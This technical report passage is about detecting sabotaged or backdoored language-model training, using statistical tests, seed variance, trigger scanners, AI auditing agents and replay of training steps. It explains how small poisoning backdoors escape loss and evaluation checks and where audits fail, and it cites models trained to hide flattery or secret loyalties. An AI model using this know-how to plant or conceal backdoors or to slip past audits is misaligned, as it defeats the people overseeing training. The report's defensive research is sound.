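Evaluation suites measure what the finished model can do, whereas loss curves and gradient norms describe the training process. The model answers thousands of questions, and the suite's score is based on how many it gets right. Scores vary even when nobody has tampered with training. A different selection of questions would have given a slightly different score, and two runs of the same recipe produce models of slightly different ability. Adding questions reduces the sampling error but not the difference between runs.

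### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose an investigator gives the same $N$ questions to a reference model and a suspect model. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better. Let $b$ be the number that only the reference model answers correctly and $c$ the number that only the suspect model answers correctly. The drop in accuracy is $(b-c)/N$. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the standard error of the drop is

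$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the share of questions on which the models disagree. With 10,000 questions and 10% disagreement, the standard error is 0.32 percentage points. The $2.5\sigma$ rule then gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.8 points.

This comparison is McNemar's test. Its one-sided version calculates the probability that a fair coin tossed $b+c$ times would give at least $b$ heads. With 1,000 disagreements, the drop is significant at the 5% level if the reference model is right in at least 527 of them, an observed drop of 0.54 points. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of about 0.8 points.

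When two models answer the same questions, much of the sampling error in the difference between their scores cancels, as it does when two runs use the same validation text. A common mistake is to treat the scores as independent, which at 50% accuracy gives a standard error of 0.71 points for the difference and a minimum detectable effect of 1.8 points. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that this overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

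Small benchmarks often miss small differences even with the paired test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimates the minimum detectable effect for the standard language benchmarks of the time. It was 0.67 points for a benchmark with 9,796 questions and 5.3 points for one with 147. The paper also notes that when a weak test gives a significant result, it tends to exaggerate the true difference, because only overestimates cross the threshold. An investigator who finds a barely significant drop on a small benchmark should therefore expect the true drop to be smaller than the measured one.

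### The paired test on compressed models

Kübler's team tried the method on models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. One test used Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Using 8-bit numbers in the attention mechanism lowered the model's accuracy by 0.79 percentage points. Only one of the two versions answered correctly on 9% of the questions, or about 2,280, and the original was the correct one on roughly 1,240 of these. The p-value, the probability of a drop at least this large if the two versions were equally accurate, was $1.69\times10^{-5}$, or about one in 59,000. If the two versions' scores were independent, a drop of this size would occur by chance about once in 28 comparisons.

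The paper also overstates its result when it says that the method can confidently attribute drops of only 0.3% to real degradation. The claim rests on a 70-billion-weight model that lost 0.29 points on 20,282 questions. Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076 for this model. They flag a model if any of the three is below 0.05, a rule that could in principle raise the false-alarm rate to 15%. The standard error formula implies that a true drop of 0.29 points would be significant in only about 65% of such tests, even with the most sensitive method. A drop of 0.3 points is therefore close to the limit of what 20,000 questions can detect.

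The best way to combine benchmarks depends on how widely the harm is spread. Pooling all the questions works best if the model has become slightly worse at everything. If only one benchmark is affected, it is better to test the largest standardized drop and correct for having chosen the largest. A version of the 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, while the test of the largest drop gave 0.014. The second result may be a small real loss or a false alarm, since the team tested many versions. An investigator who doesn't know what a saboteur changed should use both tests, with a stricter threshold for each.

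Small rounding differences can change some answers even when nobody has altered the model. Repeating the same evaluation changed the correctness of 1.3% of the answers, and switching hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. The test raised no false alarms on these repeats. The number of changed answers is a poor measure of harm. Another 8-bit version of the model disagreed with the original on 8.7% of the questions, almost as many as the version that lost 0.79 points, but it scored 0.04 points higher than the original.

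Evaluators can save money by dropping questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler's team had the model answer the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark ten times with some randomness. For 5,604 questions, the ten answers were either all right or all wrong. Dropping these questions shortened the benchmark by almost half but kept 89% of the disagreements between the original model and the one with 8-bit attention. This shortcut assumes that harm changes the answers to the same questions as random noise does, which is reasonable for compression but less so for sabotage.

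### Why two honest runs can fail the test

The paired test checks whether two particular models are equally accurate. It suits comparisons between two versions of one trained model, because converting or copying a model should not change its ability. It would have suited BLOOM, whose faulty copies of certain layers would have damaged the model when someone merged them into one file.

Two separate training runs produce models with slightly different true accuracies even if nobody has tampered with either. Suppose two untampered models differ by 0.5 points in true accuracy and disagree on 20% of questions. With 100,000 questions, the standard error is 0.14 points and the typical p-value is about 0.0002. The difference is real, but it comes from the random seed. To attribute a difference to tampering, an investigator needs to know how much untampered runs usually differ.

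*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights three times, each time on 21 billion tokens with different starting weights and a different data order. The average scores on ten benchmarks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a range of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of about 0.25. Each score is also averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training, which makes it less noisy than a score from the final checkpoint alone.

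In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found a smaller spread when they ran only the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, using different text each time. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average of ten benchmarks, but up to 0.9 for a single benchmark. Because the three models shared 90% of their training, these figures leave out most of the variation between full runs. They are a suitable baseline for detecting a fault that began in the last tenth of training, but would cause false alarms if used to compare two complete runs.

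Individual benchmarks can vary much more. Across the eight seeds in *Physics of Language Models*, scores differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 points on FDA, which tests extracting facts from documents. If the scores follow a bell curve, a range of 9 points among eight runs implies a standard deviation of about 3. Scores still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed.

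Scores can vary even more between fine-tuning runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, adapted existing models to reason in Greek. When accuracy failed to improve, they blamed their training data and built five more datasets over several weeks. They then repeated one setup with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain.

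An investigator who had only the run that scored 68.7 might well have suspected sabotage, because 41% of its answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that reliably detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 runs of each kind. Pretraining can also produce bad seeds, and van der Wal's team found two among fifty.

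### What three clean runs can detect

Suppose an investigator has one suspect run and three clean runs of the same recipe, and that the true ability of honest runs has a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.5 points. This is twice the spread that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured, but plausible for a less stable recipe or a narrower suite. With unlimited questions, the minimum detectable effect is

$$\delta = 2.49\times0.5\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 1.4\ \text{points}$$

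With only $N$ questions, each run's score also varies with the particular questions it happens to get right. If two honest models disagree on a share $p$ of the questions, this adds a variance of $p/2N$ to each score, so $\tau$ becomes $\sqrt{\tau^2+p/2N}$. The table uses $p = 0.2$.

| Questions | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.7 points |
| 100,000 | 1.5 points |
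| Unlimited | 1.4 points |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 questions nearly halves the minimum detectable effect, but adding more questions beyond that barely lowers it. As with final loss, more clean runs don't help much if the investigator knows $\tau$. Even unlimited clean runs would lower the last figure only to 1.2 points.

If $\tau$ must be estimated from the three clean runs alone, the minimum detectable effect with unlimited questions rises from 1.4 to 2.3 points. With the 3-billion-weight model's standard deviation of 0.25 points, it rises from 0.7 to 1.1 points.

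### Choosing benchmarks that respond to damage

A benchmark is useful for detecting a small capability loss if a worse model scores clearly lower and honest runs score about the same as each other. *Signal and Noise* defines a benchmark's signal as its ability to separate better models from worse ones, and its noise as its random variability during training. The ratio of signal to noise is a better guide to a benchmark's usefulness than either one alone.

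An investigator can estimate a similar ratio from a few small runs. The next table shows this ratio for data from Yamaguchi's team. The signal is the number of points a 3-billion-weight model gained when its training text doubled from 21 to 42 billion tokens. The noise is the standard deviation across the three seeds at 21 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain from doubling | Standard deviation | Ratio |
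|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 5.5 points | 0.35 points | 16 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 5.0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 4.8 | 0.67 | 7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 3.8 | 1.03 | 4 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 1.4 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 0.9 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Average of the full suite | 3.7 | 0.25 | 15 |

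These ratios are rough because each standard deviation comes from three runs and each gain from one, but the differences between them are large. HellaSwag alone is about as sensitive to lost training as the whole suite, while Social IQa is nearly useless for detecting it. HellaSwag was also relatively stable across the eight seeds in *Physics of Language Models*.

Dropping the noisiest benchmarks can therefore make the average more sensitive, but a suite reduced to HellaSwag would miss damage to mathematics or code. Giving noisy benchmarks less weight in the average, while still examining each one separately, is better. The investigator should choose the weights before seeing the suspect run's scores, because otherwise it is easy to find weights that make an honest run look bad.

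Scoring a single checkpoint adds noise that is easy to avoid by averaging several. Yamaguchi's team compared two training methods across 12 combinations of model size and data, using a grammar test called BLiMP. In half of these comparisons, the method that scored higher at the last checkpoint scored lower on the average of six checkpoints. For the average of the ten main benchmarks, both ways of scoring always ranked the methods in the same order, but their estimates of the gap between the methods differed by 0.54 points on average.

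Kübler's team left a set of difficult mathematics problems out of its tests of the 70-billion-weight model because even the original scored near zero, owing to a mismatch in how the software read the answers. Such a benchmark can't show a loss, since a model that had lost all its mathematical ability would have received almost the same score.

### How small changes in loss affect scores

Gao's team trained the same 1.6-billion-weight model on 160 and 240 billion tokens. The extra text lowered its perplexity from 13.2 to 12.9 and raised its average score from 55.7 to 56.7. The score therefore rose about one point for a drop of 0.023 nats in the loss, though rounding in the published perplexities means the true drop could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.031 nats.

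A 1.7-billion-weight model trained with a tenth less compute is worse by 0.01 nats, which at that rate would lower its score by about 0.4 points. That is below the 0.7 points for the more stable recipe and well below the 1.4 points in the worked example. Even cutting the training text by a third, from 240 to 160 billion tokens, would lower the score by only about one point. With $\tau$ at 0.5 points and three clean runs, the investigator would miss a drop of that size almost half the time.

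Validation loss is much more sensitive to this kind of harm than evaluation scores are. A rise of 0.023 nats is more than eight times the standard deviation between seeds in the small OpenEuroLLM model, while a one-point drop in score is two to four times the spread between honest runs. These figures come from models of different sizes, but the gap is wide enough that an investigator looking for wasted compute should start with the loss.

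The conversion only works within one training recipe. Gao and colleagues also trained a model with each document's web address placed before its text for the first 90% of training. Its perplexity was 13.3, slightly worse than that of the standard model trained on the same amount of text, but it scored 56.7, a point higher. Harmful changes to the training data could presumably lower a model's scores while its loss looks normal.

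Evaluations can also compare models whose losses are not comparable, for example because the models use different tokenizers. SmolLM3's team compared scores in this way and so discovered that the model's starting weights were correlated.

### A fault that users noticed first

An evaluation score depends on the model's weights and on the software and hardware that run it. When Kübler's team tested a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model, its accuracy appeared to fall from 57% to 18%. A spot check with different software showed a much smaller drop, which suggested a bug in the original software.

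A real fault can also leave evaluation scores normal. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three bugs that had made its Claude models' answers worse over the previous weeks. The bugs were in the systems that served the models to users, not in training. Users complained, but the company's evaluations did not capture the degradation they described. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

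Evaluations may also have missed one bug because it initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If it had affected the same share of an evaluation's questions and the model had got all of them wrong, a score of 50% would have fallen by 0.4 points. That is half the minimum detectable effect of a paired test with 10,000 questions and 10% disagreement. In the worst hour, the bug affected 16% of requests, which by the same calculation could have lowered the score by 8 points. An evaluation could easily have detected that drop, but only if its questions had gone through the affected servers at the time.

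## Why targeted changes in behavior escape average measures

Average loss can hide a narrow fault because even severe damage barely changes the average if it is confined to a few inputs. In the same way, an evaluation score could hide the Claude bug that initially affected only 0.8% of requests.

### The dilution rule

Suppose a validation set has $N$ tokens. A change makes the model worse by an average of $d$ nats on a share $f$ of them and leaves the rest as they were. The total loss rises by $fNd$, so the average rises by

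$$\Delta L = \frac{fNd}{N} = f\,d$$

If the loss rises by 0.2 nats on a subject such as medicine that makes up 0.5% of the validation tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.001 nats. This is less than half the standard deviation between seeds in the small OpenEuroLLM model. The damage to the subject is still severe, because in the model with 1.7 billion weights and 80 billion tokens, a rise of 0.2 nats across all text would be equivalent to training with about an eighth of the compute. A test with five clean runs of the small OpenEuroLLM model could detect a rise of 0.009 nats in the average, so the loss on medical text would have to rise by 1.8 nats before the test reliably detected it.

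The loss on the medical text alone shows the full 0.2-nat change. This loss is averaged over fewer tokens, but with a validation set as large as the one Ajroldi's team used, its sampling error would still be only about 0.009 nats.

Average loss also gives more weight to common words. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that reports loss separately for many kinds of text, shows that frequent tokens contribute a substantial part of the total loss because they occur so often, even though their average loss is low. A change confined to rare names or technical terms therefore has little effect on the average.

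### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Altering a model's behavior on a few inputs can take very little training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest public experiment on this, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was a short phrase, and the behavior was producing gibberish.

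The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and twice as much. They used three seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models. They then had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

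The backdoor failed with 100 altered documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Success depended on the number of altered documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Even if the loss on each of those tokens were 5 nats higher than on an ordinary token, the average training loss over the run would rise by 0.000008 nats. The closest pair of same-seed repeats in Li and colleagues' experiments differed by more than ten times that amount. In a single step with a batch of 2 million tokens, one altered document of average length would raise the loss by about 0.004 nats, which is hard to distinguish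 from batch noise of 0.05 nats.

Validation loss would not reveal the change either, because ordinary validation text does not contain the trigger. In Anthropic's charts of the experiment, the perplexity of text generated without the trigger stays low and flat.

In a related experiment, Souly's team used a few batches of altered text to teach an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model's scores on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one point. The largest change was on a logic test where the team's own score for the unaltered model differed from the published one by 1.5 points.

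These backdoors were simple, and in the team's tests they did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Other researchers have found that backdoors they planted in larger models after pretraining can survive such training. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models or more complex behaviors.

A test aimed at the right behavior can still detect a very small alteration. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred the answer that the altered text promoted. In a model with 65 million weights, altering 0.001% of the training tokens raised this rate from 55.3% to 58.3%. Altering 0.1% raised it by 18.6 points, and further training as an assistant removed about 60% of that rise. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, this further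 training removed more than 85% of the effect.

Making a model worse at everything requires far more altered text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise approximately followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on model size and training time. If $a$ is 1, a tenth of the corruption does a tenth of the harm, and if $a$ is 2 it does a hundredth. The team deliberately used larger shares than backdoor studies do and warns that the formula may fail at very small ones, so it cannot give the general harm from 250 documents.

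### Splitting the loss into 200 slices

An investigator can avoid much of the dilution by splitting the validation loss into slices, for example by subject, language or source, but this increases the number of false alarms. With 200 slices and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, a run without tampering would produce ten false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the investigator can divide the rate for each slice by 200, to 0.025%. This raises the threshold from 1.645 to 3.48 standard deviations and the minimum detectable effect from $2.5\sigma$ to $4.3\sigma$.

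This assumes that the investigator knows $\sigma$ for every slice. The next table also shows the results when $\sigma$ has to be estimated from a few clean runs. The calculation assumes that clean runs differ by 0.01 nats on each slice, almost four times the spread in the small OpenEuroLLM model's average loss.

| Clean runs | Minimum detectable effect, one slice chosen in advance | Minimum detectable effect, any of 200 slices |
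|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.033 nats | 0.14 nats |
| 10 | 0.028 nats | 0.068 nats |
| Unlimited | 0.025 nats | 0.043 nats |

Slicing makes the test less sensitive when there are few clean runs. If $\sigma$ is estimated from five runs for each of 200 slices, some estimates will be far too small by chance, and the threshold has to be high enough to prevent false alarms on those slices. With five clean runs, the test can still catch the 0.2-nat rise on medical text, but it would miss a 0.1-nat rise about half the time.

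Dividing the false-alarm rate is stricter than necessary if the slices tend to move together, and they probably do. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) compared the losses of published models on thousands of web domains and found that a few shared patterns dominated the variation. Those models differed in much more than their seeds, but a run with an unlucky seed is probably also slightly worse on most kinds of text at once. The investigator can remove this shared part by subtracting the run's overall gap from the gap on each slice:

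$$r_k = (L_k-\bar L_k)-(L-\bar L)$$

Here $L_k$ is the suspect run's loss on slice $k$, $L$ is its average loss, and bars mark averages over the clean runs. A targeted change leaves one unusually large $r_k$, but an innocent change in the training data can do the same. In *Paloma*, some models differed from the rest by a steady amount across domains, while others, often trained only on text from web crawls, had irregular gaps on particular domains.

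The dilution rule also applies within each slice, so the choice of slices matters. If the change affects only a tenth of the medical text, such as questions about one drug, a 0.2-nat rise there becomes 0.02 nats for the slice, which is too small to detect reliably even with unlimited clean runs. Harm spread evenly over all text is easier to detect in the overall average than in slices, so an investigator should test both and divide the false-alarm rate between them.

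Slicing weakens tests on evaluation scores more than tests on loss because a benchmark has far fewer questions than a validation set has tokens. If an investigator divides 10,000 questions into 200 slices of 50, the paired test can reach the 0.025% level on a slice only if the two models disagree on at least 12 questions. If they disagree on exactly 12, the suspect model has to be wrong on all of them, a fall of 24 points. Such a fall would lower the overall score by only 0.12 points, so slicing still helps, but it can detect only severe damage to a skill.

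### Behavior that no test triggers

If no test input sets off the behavior, $f$ is zero and the average stays the same however large $d$ is. Splitting the average does not help. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user after a trigger phrase. With a working backdoor of this kind, the model agrees on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, while its accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%.

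Testing more random prompts helps little when the trigger is rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 100,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. A trigger that is an arbitrary string of words may never occur by chance.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. They compared an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's output by slightly altering an input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two procedures' models apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

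One theorem concerns testers who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. It assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of modern cryptography requires. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Any average that such a tester computes over the inputs they can find is therefore the same for both models.

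The other main theorem allows the tester to see the weights and training data as well, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These have a single hidden layer with fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, which the tester may also see. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The tester could calculate the whole loss curve from the weights, data and random numbers, so under the same assumption the telemetry cannot reveal the backdoor either.

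Neither theorem shows that a backdoor in an ordinary language model is undetectable. Goldwasser's team did not try to hide the first kind from someone who inspects the weights. The second kind depends on a layer that training never changes, whereas ordinary training updates every layer, and the team left open whether the backdoor would survive that. They also think that backdoors planted through altered training data would probably be detectable. Both theorems concern an attacker who can flip a classifier's answer at will, not a model that has become worse at one skill.

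*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to networks with many layers. The weights of the honest and altered models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell them apart barely better than chance. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences between inputs too much. Unlike the earlier one, this backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output.

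*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender can sometimes learn the rule that a backdoor planted through training data uses to recognise its triggers. The result applies when the rule enters training only through the labels of altered examples, as in most published backdoors for language models. If training can teach the rule to the model, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the planted rule was 86% to 94% accurate on new inputs, and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was too hard for the defender to learn, the backdoor did not work on new inputs either. However, the defender first needs examples of the trigger.

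### How well other checks work

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger without assuming what the trigger or the behavior is. It looks for three internal signs of a backdoor. AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that had a fixed hidden output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

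Models tend to memorise altered training text, which the scanner tries to draw out by letting the model write freely. This yields little useful text when the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. Comparing the suspect model's internal activity with that of a second model made that text stand out clearly.

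*ToxScreen* (2026) tested searches for triggers on about 800 altered models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Ranking candidate phrases by how often they produced the bad behavior found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They produced strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons, so a string that causes bad behavior does not prove that a backdoor exists. Ranking can succeed only if the trigger is among the candidates and the investigator knows which behavior to score.

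Another approach is to have an AI agent question the suspect model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors such as flattery or secret loyalties and trained them not to admit to these. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned the behavior from written descriptions. It gave little advantage over chat on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by late-2026 standards, so a current one might do better. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the results give no false-alarm rate.

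Investigators can also look for anomalies in the weights themselves. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes this and reconstructing the trigger as the two main methods the programme settled on. Many detectors worked across different model designs but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, also question whether high accuracy on standard benchmarks carries over to backdoors planted in other ways. Because a saboteur chooses how to plant the change, published detection rates probably overstate how often deliberate changes would be caught. All these methods search for the behavior or its traces, whereas replaying recorded training steps doesn't require guessing what the behavior is.

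## Reference runs, replays and tensor comparisons

An investigator can check the training against a reference that shows what an honest run would have done, instead of guessing at a hidden behavior. The table lists the main kinds of reference, roughly from least to most precise.

| Reference | Extra compute | What counts as a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| A past run | None | A gap in loss or scores larger than honest runs usually show |
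| A short fixed run after each code change | A few dozen steps | Any difference in the logged numbers |
| A shadow run, which repeats the whole run alongside the original | As much as the run itself | A gap larger than chance explains, or any difference if both runs are exactly repeatable |
| Replay of randomly chosen steps | From a few hundred steps | Any difference in the resulting weights |
| Several machines recomputing the same layer | Below 1% of the run | Any machine that disagrees with the majority |
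| Intermediate results of a simple, trusted program | One step on each program | A difference larger than rounding explains |

### Past runs and the gaps that teams accept

Comparing against a past run, such as the one that exposed SmolLM3's fault, requires no additional training run. But engineers have to decide how large a gap to accept, and they can be lenient. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes how Argonne National Laboratory moved AuroraGPT-2B, a 2-billion-weight model, from one training framework to another. At the same number of tokens, the losses under the two frameworks differed by about 0.02 nats. The talk attributes the gap to run-to-run noise and concludes that the switch preserved the training behavior.

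For the model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 80 billion tokens, losing about 20% of the compute would raise the loss by 0.02 nats. AuroraGPT-2B trains on trillions of tokens, so each additional token lowers its loss by less. Under the OpenEuroLLM formula relating loss to weights and tokens, a gap of 0.02 nats after 4.67 trillion tokens would correspond to losing nearly half of those tokens, although this extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit the formula.

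Whether a gap of 0.02 nats is noise depends on the spread $\sigma$ between honest runs. The gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.0027 nats, as in the small OpenEuroLLM model, a 0.02-nat gap is five standard deviations and almost certainly real. If $\sigma$ is 0.011 nats, the largest published value, the same gap is only 1.3 standard deviations. The talk reports no measured $\sigma$. The new framework may well have been sound, but a team that accepts a gap of 0.02 nats would also accept a fault that wasted a tenth of the compute.

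### A short run after every code change

Argonne's engineers use a much stricter test when the code changes within one framework. They maintain their own version of a public framework and merged other people's changes into it 46 times in seven weeks. Each merge must pass a 50-step training run with fixed seeds and deterministic settings (Foreman, 2026, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*). The loss, gradient norm and peak memory use must match stored values bit for bit. If any value differs, the engineers search the merged changes for the cause.

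This test is so sensitive because two runs that perform the same operations in the same order give identical results, with no noise to hide a difference. A mismatch in the last digit is enough to flag a run. Training also tends to magnify small differences in the weights, so even a tiny change can grow over 50 steps until it appears in the logged numbers.

The test caught a fault in the telemetry. AuroraGPT's vocabulary has 256,128 tokens, and an untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over them, so the loss should start near $\ln(256{,}128) \approx 12.45$ nats. After one merge, the logged starting loss was 1.07 in runs that split individual layers across processors. The software had skipped a sum across 12 groups of processors but still divided by 12. The gradients were correct and the model trained normally, so the loss curve would have had a normal shape at a twelfth of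 its true height.

Harmless changes also make this test fail, for example when a faster program adds the same numbers in a different order. Someone then has to decide that the difference is harmless and store new reference values. A harmful change in the same merge could become part of the new reference. The test also misses faults that appear only after step 50, on more machines than the test uses, or with other data.

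Cloud providers test hardware in a similar way, by comparing a small training run with precomputed results, as Ma and colleagues describe.

### A full shadow run

A shadow run covers everything that a 50-step test leaves out, but it doubles the compute. If it uses a different seed and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the final loss is 0.0027 nats, comparing the two final losses can reliably detect a difference of about 0.0095 nats. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, that difference is equivalent to losing a tenth of the training compute. With the same seeds and data order, the two runs differ only through rounding. Li's repeated runs imply a standard deviation of 0.0009 nats, which would lower the detectable difference to about 0.003 nats, or 3% to 4% of the compute. Curve collapse, as used in the Celerity run, is a substitute that needs less compute.

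A shadow run on the same code and data repeats any fault in them, but it can still expose a defective machine or a change someone made by hand during the original run.

If both runs are exactly repeatable, the investigator can compare weights instead of losses. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes such a scheme for a client who pays someone else to train a model. An auditor repeats the training, and both sides compute hashes of their weights, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of the data changes. Each side then combines its hashes in a tree with a single hash at the root. If the two roots match, so do all the hashed weights. Ordinary rounding differences make two honest runs disagree, so the scheme works only if the software controls the rounding.

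*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) presents a way to settle a disagreement about a training run without repeating the whole run. Two companies train the same model and send a referee the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs. Both companies then rerun only the stretch between that checkpoint and the previous one, with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this process until they find the first training step on which they disagree. These reruns take less than 6% of the original computation. The companies then compare hashes for each operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes the first operation whose results differ to learn who was wrong.

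This procedure identifies the correct result if at least one company is honest. It also takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof that the training was correct. According to Arun and colleagues, such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they verify. For a model with 125 million weights, proving one training step took about 15 minutes.

The two companies may own different hardware, so *Verde* comes with RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that fixes the order of every addition. On one type of GPU, RepOps made training a Llama model with about 1 billion weights around 60% slower.

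### Replaying a random sample of steps

An investigator who can repeat training steps exactly needs to repeat only some of them. Google's report on its first Gemini models, which HackerNoon reprints, says the company expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two and used deterministic replay to isolate the incorrect computations.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adapts replay to cases where the company training the model may be dishonest. During training, the company records the loss, the size of the update and a hash of the model's state at every step, and saves a full checkpoint every few steps. At the end, it commits to the whole record so that it can't change anything later. The auditor picks steps at random only after this commitment. For each one, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results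 bit for bit. The checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generators, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data, because a step can't be repeated from the weights alone.

If a fraction $q$ of the steps is wrong, the probability that $s$ random replays include at least one of them is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^s$$

If 1% of the steps in a run are altered, replaying 300 randomly chosen steps finds at least one altered step with a probability of $1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$. When a fraction $q$ of the steps is altered, reaching that probability takes about $3/q$ replays, a number that hardly depends on the length of the run. In a run of three million steps, 300 steps are 0.01% of the work. Skipping 1% of the updates wastes about as much training as losing 1% of the tokens. Detecting that in the final loss would take about 110 altered and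 110 clean runs of the small OpenEuroLLM model.

Rare alterations take many more replays to detect. With batches of 2 million tokens, the 250 altered documents in the largest run of Souly's backdoor experiment would affect at most 0.2% of the steps, so it would take about 1,600 replays to have a 95% chance of finding one. A replay reveals an altered document only if the document is missing from the data the company was supposed to use. If someone added it to the official dataset beforehand, the replay will match the recorded result. A single altered step in a long run would almost certainly go undetected, because later steps continue correctly from the altered weights and pass their own replays.

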